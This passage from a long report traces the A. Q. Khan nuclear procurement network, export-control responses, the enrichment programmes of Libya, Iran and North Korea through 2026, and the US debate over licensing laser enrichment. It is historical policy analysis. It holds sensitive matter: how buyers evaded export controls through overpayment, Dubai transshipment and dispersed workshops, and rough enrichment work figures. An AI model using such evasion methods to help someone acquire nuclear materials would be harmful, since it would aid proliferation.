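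Some of these imports looked ordinary. In 1976, for example, Van Doorne Transmissie, a Dutch company developing a new vehicle transmission, supplied Pakistan with about 6,200 tubes of specially hard steel. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that the company had no export licence and, according to the economics ministry, kept shipping despite spoken and written warnings. Its manager said they were "very common tubes" that anyone could order anywhere. A Dutch official conceded that the government did not generally require licences for steel tubing, though it expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one. A court acquitted the company and FDO in 1984.

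In 1977 the British authorities discovered that Pakistan had bought inverters, which control centrifuge motors, from Emerson Electric and was trying to buy more, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023).

High prices did not stop Pakistan from buying parts. Corera describes buyers who took drawings to European businessmen, asked what a part would cost and then offered 50 percent more. The Kahuta plant had no customers to lose by overpaying, and the extra money gave suppliers a reason to keep quiet.

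Pakistan also needed uranium in the form of a gas, which China supplied in return for help with building an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, according to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Khan had earlier briefed Chinese nuclear officials on what he had brought from the Netherlands, when he went to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976. In the early 1980s he also obtained the blueprints of a Chinese bomb. Urenco's designs could not have helped Pakistan to design a bomb, and Khan's rivals at the atomic energy commission developed the country's first nuclear weapons.

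Khan's staff spent the rest of the time learning what no blueprint could fully teach them. Roughly seven years passed between producing their first enriched uranium and having enough for one weapon. Union Carbide's experimental cascade had taken only 15 months, but Khan's staff had to build an industrial plant and keep it running while foreign governments tried to stop companies from supplying the parts.

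Pakistan's experience does not settle the argument between Kemp and those who think a poor country needs foreign help. Kemp is writing about the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, but Khan brought home the designs of a company that was building machines to compete in the fuel market. A simpler machine might have made Pakistan less dependent on European suppliers. Pakistan never tried to build one alone, so nobody knows how long that would have taken.

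### Export controls from 1974 to the 1990s

Governments tightened their export controls several times in these years, usually after discovering that a country had got round the existing ones. They first did so after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis of the safeguards bargain. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. These contain a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The list covered nuclear material, reactors, and plants and equipment specially designed for work such as enrichment.

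Much of what Pakistan wanted fell outside such a list. Tubes and inverters have many uses, and a government that controlled them all would have had to license a lot of innocent trade. Knowledge was even harder to control. In another cable, the US Embassy in The Hague reported that Dutch officials admitted to "grey areas" in their rules. The officials could not stop an engineering firm from advising on a foreign enrichment plant unless the information was classified or the firm had ties to the Dutch centrifuge programme.

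By late 1978 the British and US governments had found traces of secret Pakistani purchasing organisations, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. They responded with a secret diplomatic campaign against Pakistan's purchases of what they called "gray area" technology. The National Security Archive (2011) reconstructed the campaign from declassified telegrams. The campaign may explain part of the delay at Kahuta, though nobody has measured its effect.

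The United States also cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, Washington needed Pakistan as an ally. Nine months after imposing the sanctions, it offered to waive them and provide hundreds of millions of dollars in aid, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Two aid packages worth billions of dollars followed.

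In 1992 the NSG added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools, and asked governments to license their export. Pakistan had by then been buying such goods for about 17 years. The NSG added the list after the Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme with equipment from Western companies. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, the German firm Leybold Heraeus and its sister companies had been a major supplier to secret programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan before the firm reformed itself in the early 1990s.

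The group's membership grew as well. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1994) lists Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary among the countries that notified the agency of their export policies in March 1994. But the NSG is voluntary, and each member enforces the rules through its own laws and customs officers. South Africa and Turkey joined, and workshops in both countries went on to make centrifuge equipment for Khan's customers. Albright and Hinderstein found that membership had helped these firms, because other members sent them goods with hardly any check on the final use.

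### How the buying network began to sell

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was replacing the P-1 with a faster, more productive machine, the P-2. That left him with surplus P-1 parts and contacts who knew how to obtain more. He reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services, which had been following his purchases for years, assumed everything was for Kahuta.

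The network made its first known major sale to Iran, in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Khan was not there. European businessmen apparently drove the deal, and Khan received less than a quarter of the proceeds, according to Corera. The businessmen had made money supplying Pakistan and had realized that other governments might pay for the same goods. North Korea and Libya became customers in the 1990s. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990, partly because its officials suspected a trap.

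From the late 1980s, Khan and his colleagues published technical papers on centrifuges that included details Western governments kept classified. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the papers also served as advertising.

At first the network could sell equipment that Pakistan no longer wanted. But Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, each with about 100 components, or about a million parts in all. Pakistan's surplus could not cover that, so the network decided to have the machines made elsewhere. It used about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each making the components that suited its equipment. The network collected the parts in Dubai before sending them on to Libya. Khan had moved goods for Pakistan through Dubai since the late 1970s, and its free-trade zone imposed few meaningful controls.

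The best-known workshop was in Malaysia, which did not belong to the NSG and had weak export laws. In December 2001 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who managed much of the network's money, signed a $13 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering for 25,000 aluminium components, or about $520 apiece. The company later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. An engineering firm with no nuclear experience could evidently make many centrifuge components to order.

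It could not make all of them. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company, Tradefin, built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. Tradefin also tried and failed to make the P-2's rotor, the part that spins. The network had money, machine tools, and the drawings and detailed manufacturing instructions for almost every part, but Tradefin seems to have lacked the tacit knowledge of people who had made rotors before.

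Perkovich's *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), which draws on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll, concludes that most of the central figures were well-to-do Westerners motivated mainly by greed. They offered other justifications. Peter Griffin, a British supplier, thought the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick" than if only a couple of people did. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, said he was three years from retirement when he realised what the work might be for, and that a whistleblower would have lost his job and become unemployable. Veerman's experience at FDO suggests this fear was reasonable.

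Khan's own motives are less clear. Albright and Hinderstein mention money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. Corera doubts money mattered most, since Khan could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's programme without the risk of selling abroad. He thinks Khan resented, and wanted to break, a system in which a few countries kept the bomb and forbade it to others.

### What the Pakistani government knew

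Khan said in 2004 that he had acted alone, and the Pakistani government agreed, but many outside experts doubted it. Mishra makes the fullest case against the government in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (2006). Mishra wrote for an institute in India, Pakistan's rival, but much of the argument rests on the undisputed facts that the army guarded Pakistan's nuclear sites and its intelligence service watched them. Mishra finds it inconceivable that Khan could have shipped centrifuges abroad without official help. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, also said she did not believe he had acted alone.

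The suspicion is strongest over North Korea, which was helping Khan's laboratory develop a missile. Military staff travelled there with him. According to a *Washington Post* report that Mishra cites, Khan told investigators that three successive army chiefs, including Musharraf, had known of and approved his nuclear dealings with North Korea. One of them, Jehangir Karamat, denied any knowledge. Musharraf denied that Pakistan had traded nuclear technology for missiles and said Pakistan had paid for everything it received.

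Some evidence also supports the government. Khan's laboratory had been almost free of outside supervision since 1976, because Bhutto wanted speed. Lin notes that Khan did not even appear to use the generous exemptions in Pakistan's export rules, since nobody was checking him. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the body in charge of the nuclear arsenal, said that senior commanders did not know about the dealings with North Korea until 2000. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001 and later said that suspicions of proliferation had been a critical reason. But Mishra argues that if Musharraf knew enough to dismiss Khan, he shares the blame for shipments that continued for two more years.

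Corera judges each sale separately, which fits the evidence better than a single verdict on all of them. Pakistani officials probably knew a good deal about the exchange with North Korea, which gave the state missiles. The Libyan sale looks much more like private business. On the whole, Corera believes that Khan acted alone, but within a system where one part of the state might approve something without another part knowing. We may never know more firmly how far the state was involved, because Pakistan did not let foreign investigators interview Khan and declared the matter closed in May 2006.

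### Exposure, confession and the courts

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, but stopping it was harder. Khan was a national hero, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Acting too early might also have warned suppliers whom British and American officials had not yet identified. The officials argued for years over what to do and, according to Corera, even considered blowing up factories in Malaysia.

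In 2003 the evidence of Khan's sales became too public to ignore. In February IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges in Iran and recognised the Urenco design. In September the CIA director, George Tenet, confronted Musharraf in a New York hotel room with details of Khan's business. In early October American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. They found Malaysian-made components for 1,000 centrifuges but missed another container, of parts from Turkey, that reached Libya in March 2004. Libya, which had by then renounced its weapons programme, reported the delivery itself.

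Libya's decision, announced in December 2003, did more damage to the network than the seizure, because Libyan officials handed over documents and described what they had bought and from whom. In early 2004 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told Musharraf that Washington would soon make its information public. On February 4 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him soon after but kept him under house arrest.

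The exposure led to another round of controls. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and to outlaw the spread of nuclear weapons to non-state groups. In May the NSG agreed that all its members should adopt a "catch-all" rule, which allows a government to block any export that might be going to a nuclear weapons programme, even if the item is not on a control list. That rule would have covered Van Doorne's tubes. Pakistan passed an export control law in September, with prison terms of up to 14 years, but its foreign minister said the law would not apply to Khan.

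Few of the people involved went to prison for long. Pakistan detained many of its citizens but had prosecuted none by mid-2006. Malaysia detained Tahir without publishing any charges. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's who sold equipment to Pakistan for decades, was sentenced to 12 months in 1985 but kept trading. A Dutch court convicted him again in 2005. On appeal in 2009 he received 18 months, six of them suspended, and fines of 135,000 euros, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Press release Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*. Donner had explained to parliament that Dutch law punished illegal exports but did not make it a separate crime to help another country build a bomb.

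Swiss prosecutors won convictions against three members of one family who had given Libya centrifuge data and training. Albright (2023), in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, used the court records to show that the authorities had detected almost none of this help until Libya gave up its programme. Customs inspections were unlikely to detect training sessions or computer files. Albright and Hinderstein considered the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success, and warned in 2006 that surviving copies could be used to build another network.

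## 1987 to 2026: what Libya, Iran and North Korea achieved with what they bought

Khan's network sold much the same technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In a speech printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004), President George W. Bush said all three had received designs for Pakistan's older centrifuges and for more efficient ones. Their results were very different, so comparing them can roughly test whether a country can buy enrichment instead of developing it. The test is only rough because the three governments received different amounts of equipment and help.

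| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deals | 1991, then from 1995 | 1987 and about 1995 | 1990s |
| Known payments | at least $100 million | about $3 million for one delivery | no reliable figure |
| What arrived | 22 complete centrifuges and many parts | drawings, samples and parts for several hundred centrifuges | about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan |
| First enriched uranium | never | small amounts by 2002, steady output from 2006–07 | by 2010, if its officials told the truth |
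| Position in late 2026 | dismantled in 2004 | plants bombed, one never inspected | several plants, still expanding |

### Libya: twenty years and no enriched uranium

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969, and in 1970 his deputy tried to buy a nuclear bomb from China, according to Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013). Libya had oil money and, by 1981, more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, but very few nuclear scientists. In the early 1980s it hired a German expert to develop a centrifuge. The expert left in about 1992, and Libya told the IAEA that it had not produced a working centrifuge by then. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, the programme then lost momentum until after 1995.

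Khan made his first offer to Libya in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned him down because the work required more scientific and industrial resources than Libya had, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008). That assessment was probably right. Libya left the meeting out when it disclosed its programme in 2003, and admitted it only after members of the network had told the IAEA, according to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

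In 1991 Libya agreed to buy the older P-1 centrifuge. It received some drawings and components and thought them poor value. In 1992 the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya for the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the rest of the order stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it, so the embargo may have helped Iran.

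Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, but not the rotors or magnets. Libyan staff did not successfully test a centrifuge until October 2000. They started to install three small cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

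By then Libya had placed a far larger order. In September 2000 it received two of the more advanced P-2 centrifuges and ordered 5,000 more with supporting equipment, an order it later raised to 10,000. Braut-Hegghammer puts the price at $100 million to $200 million, or $10,000 to $20,000 per centrifuge, including its share of the equipment. The White House said in March 2004 that the network had received at least $100 million from Libya, more than diplomats had previously estimated. A White House official called it "truly one-stop shopping", according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). Even $100 million is five times Kemp's low estimate for a plant able to make one weapon's worth of HEU a year.

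Components for the P-2 centrifuge began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, which a centrifuge needs to work. In January 2004 inspectors found the shipments still in unopened boxes, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004). Other components Libya had ordered never arrived. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have gone back to the sender, or somebody else might have them.

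Libya was also short of uranium gas to put into the centrifuges. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network but received about 2. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, that would have made less than 8 kg of weapons-grade material, well short of what a bomb needs. One of the three cylinders it received contained depleted uranium, a waste product of enrichment.

Libya also could not make the gas itself. In 1984 it ordered a conversion plant from a Japanese company. The plant began arriving in modules in 1986, without assembly or operating instructions and without the equipment for the final step. Most of the modules stayed in storage until 1998.

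Outsiders disagreed about how close Libya had come to a weapon. American officials said in December 2003 that the programme was much further advanced than they had expected, but a US commission called Libya "an inept bungler" in 2005. IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three or four years from starting its centrifuge plant, although it still had to find people to run it. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme both told Braut-Hegghammer that they had been about five years from a weapon. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she calls this clearly unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it.

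### Why Libya's purchase failed

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) blames Libya's failure on the weakness of its state, arguing that a dictator who wants to keep power in his own hands weakens the ministries and other institutions that might limit it. This helps him stay in office, but he needs the same institutions to plan, run and monitor a complicated technical project. Without them, he can go on paying for a failing programme because nobody competent is in a position to tell him that it is failing.

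Gaddafi went further than most dictators, dismantling much of the Libyan state in the 1970s in what he called a cultural revolution. The nuclear programme often suffered in mundane ways. Some employees stayed at home because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs to supplement poor salaries, according to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016). The government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few scientists. Foreign staff filled some gaps, but the Egyptians among them went on strike in 1977. Technicians left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would damage it, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes.

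Braut-Hegghammer compares Libya with Iraq, where Saddam Hussein built an oversized state full of competing agencies. Iraqi scientists hid their failures from Saddam and blamed one another for delays. Yet Iraq had more capable people than Libya and came much closer to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer believes it would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Bad management therefore does not always defeat a programme, although Libya had little to make up for it.

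Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, gives more weight to tacit knowledge. He argues that buyers such as Libya lacked the practical skill to use what they bought, and that governments should therefore focus on stopping suppliers such as Pakistan. Some of the IAEA's findings fit this well. Libyan engineers travelled to several continents to learn skills such as welding, machining and gas handling, but Libya said that nobody had given them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. The engineers needed three years to test a centrifuge that had arrived complete.

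However, Libya had more help than this account suggests. Its officials gave inspectors discs holding full sets of drawings for the P-1 and similar data for the P-2, along with manuals for assembly and testing. Albright considers the Swiss family's data and training critical to Libya's programme. The German expert had also been in Libya for about ten years. A laboratory cannot accumulate much tacit knowledge if its staff do not come to work, so Montgomery's explanation is partly a consequence of Braut-Hegghammer's.

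Interdiction, the interception of goods on their way to a buyer, cannot explain why Libya had no working centrifuge before 1992, or why it took so long to test the ones that arrived in 1997. It does not explain the missing rotors either, since the South African workshop that was meant to make them had tried and failed. Western governments still preferred to credit interdiction. A White House fact sheet kept by the American Presidency Project lists the seizure of centrifuge parts in October 2003 among the results of American and British intelligence work. The embargo of 1992 also delayed Libya by several years.

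The weakness of the state best explains why Libya's program made little progress in its first two decades. The order for 10,000 centrifuges is harder to judge because Libya gave it up before the delivery was complete. Even if Libya had obtained the rotors, it would still have needed to assemble the machines, connect them and keep them running, and it had never finished a cascade of even nine centrifuges.

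### Iran: from bought drawings to its own designs

Iran received drawings and sample components after the 1987 deal in Dubai. It told the IAEA that it had taken only some of what the network offered and had declined equipment for making weapon components. No firm price is public. In about 1995 Khan had his Dubai partner Tahir send two containers of centrifuge parts to Iran on an Iranian merchant ship. Iran paid about $3 million in cash, according to The Washington Times (2004). Iran seems to have spent far less on the network than Libya did.

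Iran made slow progress at first. The war with Iraq lasted until 1988, and Iranian officials later complained about the quality of the parts they had bought. Engineers first put uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, at a Tehran workshop that supposedly made watches, and by 2002 they had enriched small amounts to just over 1%. The inspectors who recognised the Urenco design in February 2003 also noticed distinctive modifications to it.

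Iran suspended enrichment for more than two years while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In April 2006 it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges at Natanz had produced uranium suitable for reactor fuel, and in 2007 it began installing thousands more. Iran took at least 12 years from its first purchase to put gas into a centrifuge and about 20 to enrich uranium steadily, whereas Pakistan produced its first enriched uranium less than three years after Khan came home.

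Unlike Libya, Iran had universities, an engineering industry and a nuclear organisation that kept working through several changes of government, and Braut-Hegghammer called it a strong state in 2016. Iran's version of the P-1 broke down often, but staff learned enough from running it to design better machines. They first adapted the P-2 and later developed their own models, some with several times the P-1's enrichment capacity, so shutting down the network could no longer stop the programme.

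### The 2015 agreement, 60% enrichment and two wars

Iran began enriching to nearly 20% in 2010 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran promised to use only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges for enrichment, to keep enrichment below 3.67% for 15 years and to limit its stockpile to 300 kg. It also accepted unusually close inspection. In return, the other governments and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions.

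IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to break the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, a level it had no convincing civilian need for.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on June 13, 2025, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram at 60% takes about 125 separative work units (SWU), so the whole stockpile represents roughly 55,000 SWU. Enriching it to 90% would add only about 2% to that work. At the average price that American utilities paid in 2025, 55,000 SWU would cost about $6 million. Iran's plants and the sanctions against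 it cost vastly more, so the price of enrichment was never Iran's main constraint.

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the campaign. The 12 days of strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA only the day before the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that was also a target. The IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

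A second war began on February 28, 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear sites. In a September 1 report, the IAEA acknowledged that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The bombing may have buried or destroyed some of it, or Iran may have moved it. In its November 13 report, the IAEA called it "critical" to resume verification without further delay, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the facilities bombed in 2025.

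### North Korea: a working plant and few certainties

North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from a reactor at Yongbyon and turned to enrichment as a second route. It bought from Khan in the 1990s, but the details are uncertain. *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, a Los Angeles Times article on the international inquiry into Khan's network, quoted one assessment that "we don't even know what North Korea got." Musharraf wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges of both types.

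North Korea probably got better help than Libya or Iran. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Albright concluded, much as Corera did, that North Korea's centrifuges came with some higher-level Pakistani support, unlike Libya's and most of Iran's. Official backing would have made it easier to send experts and train customers, but nobody has published a full account of North Korea's training.

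In November 2010 North Korea surprised three visitors from Stanford University by showing them an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, saw what looked like about 2,000 centrifuges and a modern control room. His hosts said the plant was already producing LEU for a reactor and had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, but he could not check either claim. If that capacity figure was right, the plant could instead have produced about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

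The officials also said they had started building it only in April 2009. Hecker doubted that anyone could install so many centrifuges so quickly without practising somewhere else first, and inferred that North Korea had at least one other site. If the officials were telling the truth, North Korea was enriching uranium by 2010, a little over ten years after it probably received its first centrifuges. It may have started much earlier.

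Later evidence supports Hecker's inference. The IAEA has identified a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as an undeclared enrichment plant, and in 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges. In 2025 the agency reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the one at Kangson. In June 2026 state media again showed Kim at an enrichment plant, which NK News says is probably a new one at Yongbyon.

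North Korea is also enlarging the plant that Hecker visited. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board on November 18, 2026, that the country had built a further extension, confirming what NK News had found in September (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). AFP reported that construction began in mid-September and that the outside was complete by late October (*N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public sources, so it can measure the building's roof but has to infer how many centrifuges are inside and what they produce.

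### Whether buying replaced developing

As far as anyone knows, Libya spent more on the network than any other buyer, yet it achieved the least. A buyer evidently also needs an organisation that can turn parts into a working plant, which the network could not sell. Iran and North Korea built such organisations and kept expanding their enrichment programmes long after the network collapsed.

It is less clear how much time the purchases saved. Montgomery concluded in 2005 that none of the three countries had significantly shortened its development. That was reasonable then, but Iran began steady enrichment only a year or two later, and North Korea showed a plant of industrial size in 2010. Iran still looks slow compared with the estimate by Union Carbide's analysts, who had expected a country with limited industry and access to American knowledge to need about seven years. But they were describing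 a determined effort, and Iran fought a long war and later stopped enriching during negotiations. Nobody knows how long any of the three would have taken alone, and Kemp would say that they never needed foreign help.

*Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article published by the CIA, suggests that a country without practical skill will probably fail more often in the early stages and spend more on trial and error, but will not necessarily have to stop. Iran fits this description well. Libya hardly reached the stage at which it could learn much from repeated failure.

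North Korea is an awkward case for Braut-Hegghammer's argument, because one family has ruled it since 1948, yet it has built both bombs and enrichment plants. The argument can still hold if success depends on the condition of a country's institutions and not on how much power its leader has. The Kims kept a disciplined party, an army and an arms industry, while Gaddafi dismantled his state. But it is easy to call a state strong after it has succeeded. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, which includes Libya's empty laboratories, is more persuasive as an explanation of what happened there than it would be as a way to predict which dictator will succeed next.

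### Sanctions, sabotage and bombing

Sanctions affected the three countries differently. They delayed Libya's purchases and damaged its economy, which gave Gaddafi a reason to abandon the programme in return for better relations with the West. Pressure on Iran helped produce the 2015 agreement. North Korea has expanded its enrichment under United Nations sanctions that began in 2006. Its government has been willing to let the population endure the hardship, and it could draw on support from China.

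Sabotage caused a shorter delay. Around the end of 2009, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, apparently wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran made its own centrifuges and replaced the wrecked ones within months, so the loss hurt it far less than it would have hurt a country that depended on a foreign supplier.

Military force can destroy much more, but its effect on a government's intentions is hard to predict. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) attributes most failures to badly managed states whose leaders undermine their own scientists. It warns that foreign attacks tend to unite politicians and scientists behind the bomb, so drastic action against Iran could backfire. Iraq's history partly supports this argument. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made Saddam more determined, according to Braut-Hegghammer, although his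 programme then made little progress for several years. It ended only after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found and dismantled what the wartime bombing had missed.

The attacks on Iran did far more damage to its plants than the 2015 agreement, which left thousands of centrifuges running. But while Iran kept to the agreement, inspectors could count those centrifuges and measure the uranium. They have not been able to do either at the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran also still has people who know how to design and build centrifuges.

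## 1973 to 2026: laser enrichment and the dispute over licensing it

Alongside its centrifuges, Iran experimented with enriching uranium by laser. Since the 1970s several governments had hoped that lasers would make enrichment much cheaper, and arms-control specialists had feared that this would help more countries build bombs. Neither has happened so far. By December 2026 American regulators had twice licensed a commercial laser plant, but nobody had built one.

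### How a laser can separate isotopes

Atoms and molecules absorb only certain colours of light, and uranium-235 absorbs very slightly different colours from uranium-238. An ordinary lamp emits too wide a mixture of colours to exploit the difference, but engineers can tune a laser precisely enough to affect one isotope more than the other. The atoms or molecules that absorb the light gain energy and behave differently, which lets the plant separate them from the rest. The industry calls the first step laser excitation, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026).

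The idea of separating uranium with light predates the laser. Herrick (2025), in *Comments of Will Herrick On Behalf of Kentucky Resources Council On GLE-PLEF-EIS*, recalls that in 1944 the Manhattan Project asked his father, a chemist, to investigate it. The large government programmes that began in the 1970s used lasers on vaporised uranium metal. SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a later process from the Australian company Silex Systems, uses the same uranium gas as a centrifuge plant. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *SILEX* that a country using the process would therefore still need that gas, which the IAEA monitors.

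Laser enrichment could cost less because, if lasers separate the isotopes more sharply than centrifuges do, a plant needs fewer stages and therefore less equipment, floor space and electricity. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which holds the rights to use SILEX for uranium, expects the process to cost less to build and run than centrifuges or diffusion. CSIS cautions that each pass still enriches the uranium only modestly and that outsiders have verified little of GLE's performance claims.

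### The programmes that governments cancelled

The United States made the largest investment in laser enrichment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California began developing a laser process for uranium in 1973. In 1985 the Department of Energy chose the process to replace the country's diffusion plants and abandoned a partly built centrifuge plant in Ohio. The World Nuclear Association estimates that research and development cost about $2 billion. USEC (now Centrus Energy), the newly privatised company that had taken over the government's enrichment business, cancelled the programme in June 1999 because it did not expect returns large enough to justify the risk and further spending.

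France ended a similar programme a few years later, after producing about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 2.5%. At the average price American utilities paid in 2025, that much enrichment would cost about $60,000. The French were only testing the process, but they were still far from a commercial plant.

Scientists in both countries had shown that lasers could enrich uranium, but not that they could do it more cheaply than centrifuges, which had kept improving. The cancellations are therefore better evidence about the frontier cost of laser enrichment than about its entry cost.

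### Undeclared experiments in South Korea and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its national atomic energy institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. In November the agency reported that they had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average and to 77% at most. A bomb would take more than a hundred thousand times as much. The government said it had not known about the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council, since the quantities were tiny and the experiments did not seem to have continued.

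Iran had bought laser equipment abroad over many years. In October 2003 it admitted its laser enrichment work to the IAEA, including a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad that it had dismantled that May. According to the agency, Iranian scientists had produced very small amounts of enriched uranium, and some samples reached about 15%.

Both sides of the later argument can cite these cases. A few scientists in a laboratory could enrich uranium to high levels for years without inspectors noticing. But as far as anyone knows, neither South Korea, one of the world's most advanced industrial countries, nor Iran, which was very determined, got from the laboratory to a working plant.

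### The argument of 2010 and the first licence

USEC had paid for research on SILEX from 1996 but gave up its rights in 2003. GLE, formed in 2007 and owned mainly by a joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi, began testing the process in Wilmington, North Carolina. It then applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, for permission to build a commercial plant there.

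In 2010, Francis Slakey, a physicist at Georgetown University, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, challenged the application in the journal *Nature*. According to Wuebker (2010), in *Nixing new nuclear process*, they argued that laser enrichment would save an American household no more than about $2 a month. They thought this was too little to affect how much nuclear power the country built, and therefore irrelevant to climate change. They weighed this against the danger that a smaller, cheaper process would be "easier to steal and easier to hide", as Cohen put it. Cohen wanted the government to act while only a few countries could build such a plant.

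If anything, their estimate of the saving was too high. At 2025 prices, enrichment for a large reactor costs about $15 million a year, or roughly 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A typical American household uses about 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Even if all of this were nuclear and enrichment became free, the household would save less than $2 a month, and only about a fifth of American electricity is nuclear. But the argument leaves out another benefit, having a domestic supplier, which seemed less urgent in 2010 than it did after Russia, one of the main sellers of enrichment to American utilities, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

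The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, met Slakey and Cohen. He told National Public Radio that the proposed plant was unlike the enrichment plants the NRC had licensed before, so the agency might need to look at some things again.

Slakey also worked for the American Physical Society (APS), the main American association of physicists. On November 10, 2010, the APS petitioned the NRC to change its rules, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*. The APS wanted every company applying to build an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant (which recovers plutonium from used fuel) to assess the risk that the plant would help nuclear weapons spread. In the petition, the APS did not ask the NRC to ban laser enrichment or refuse GLE a licence.

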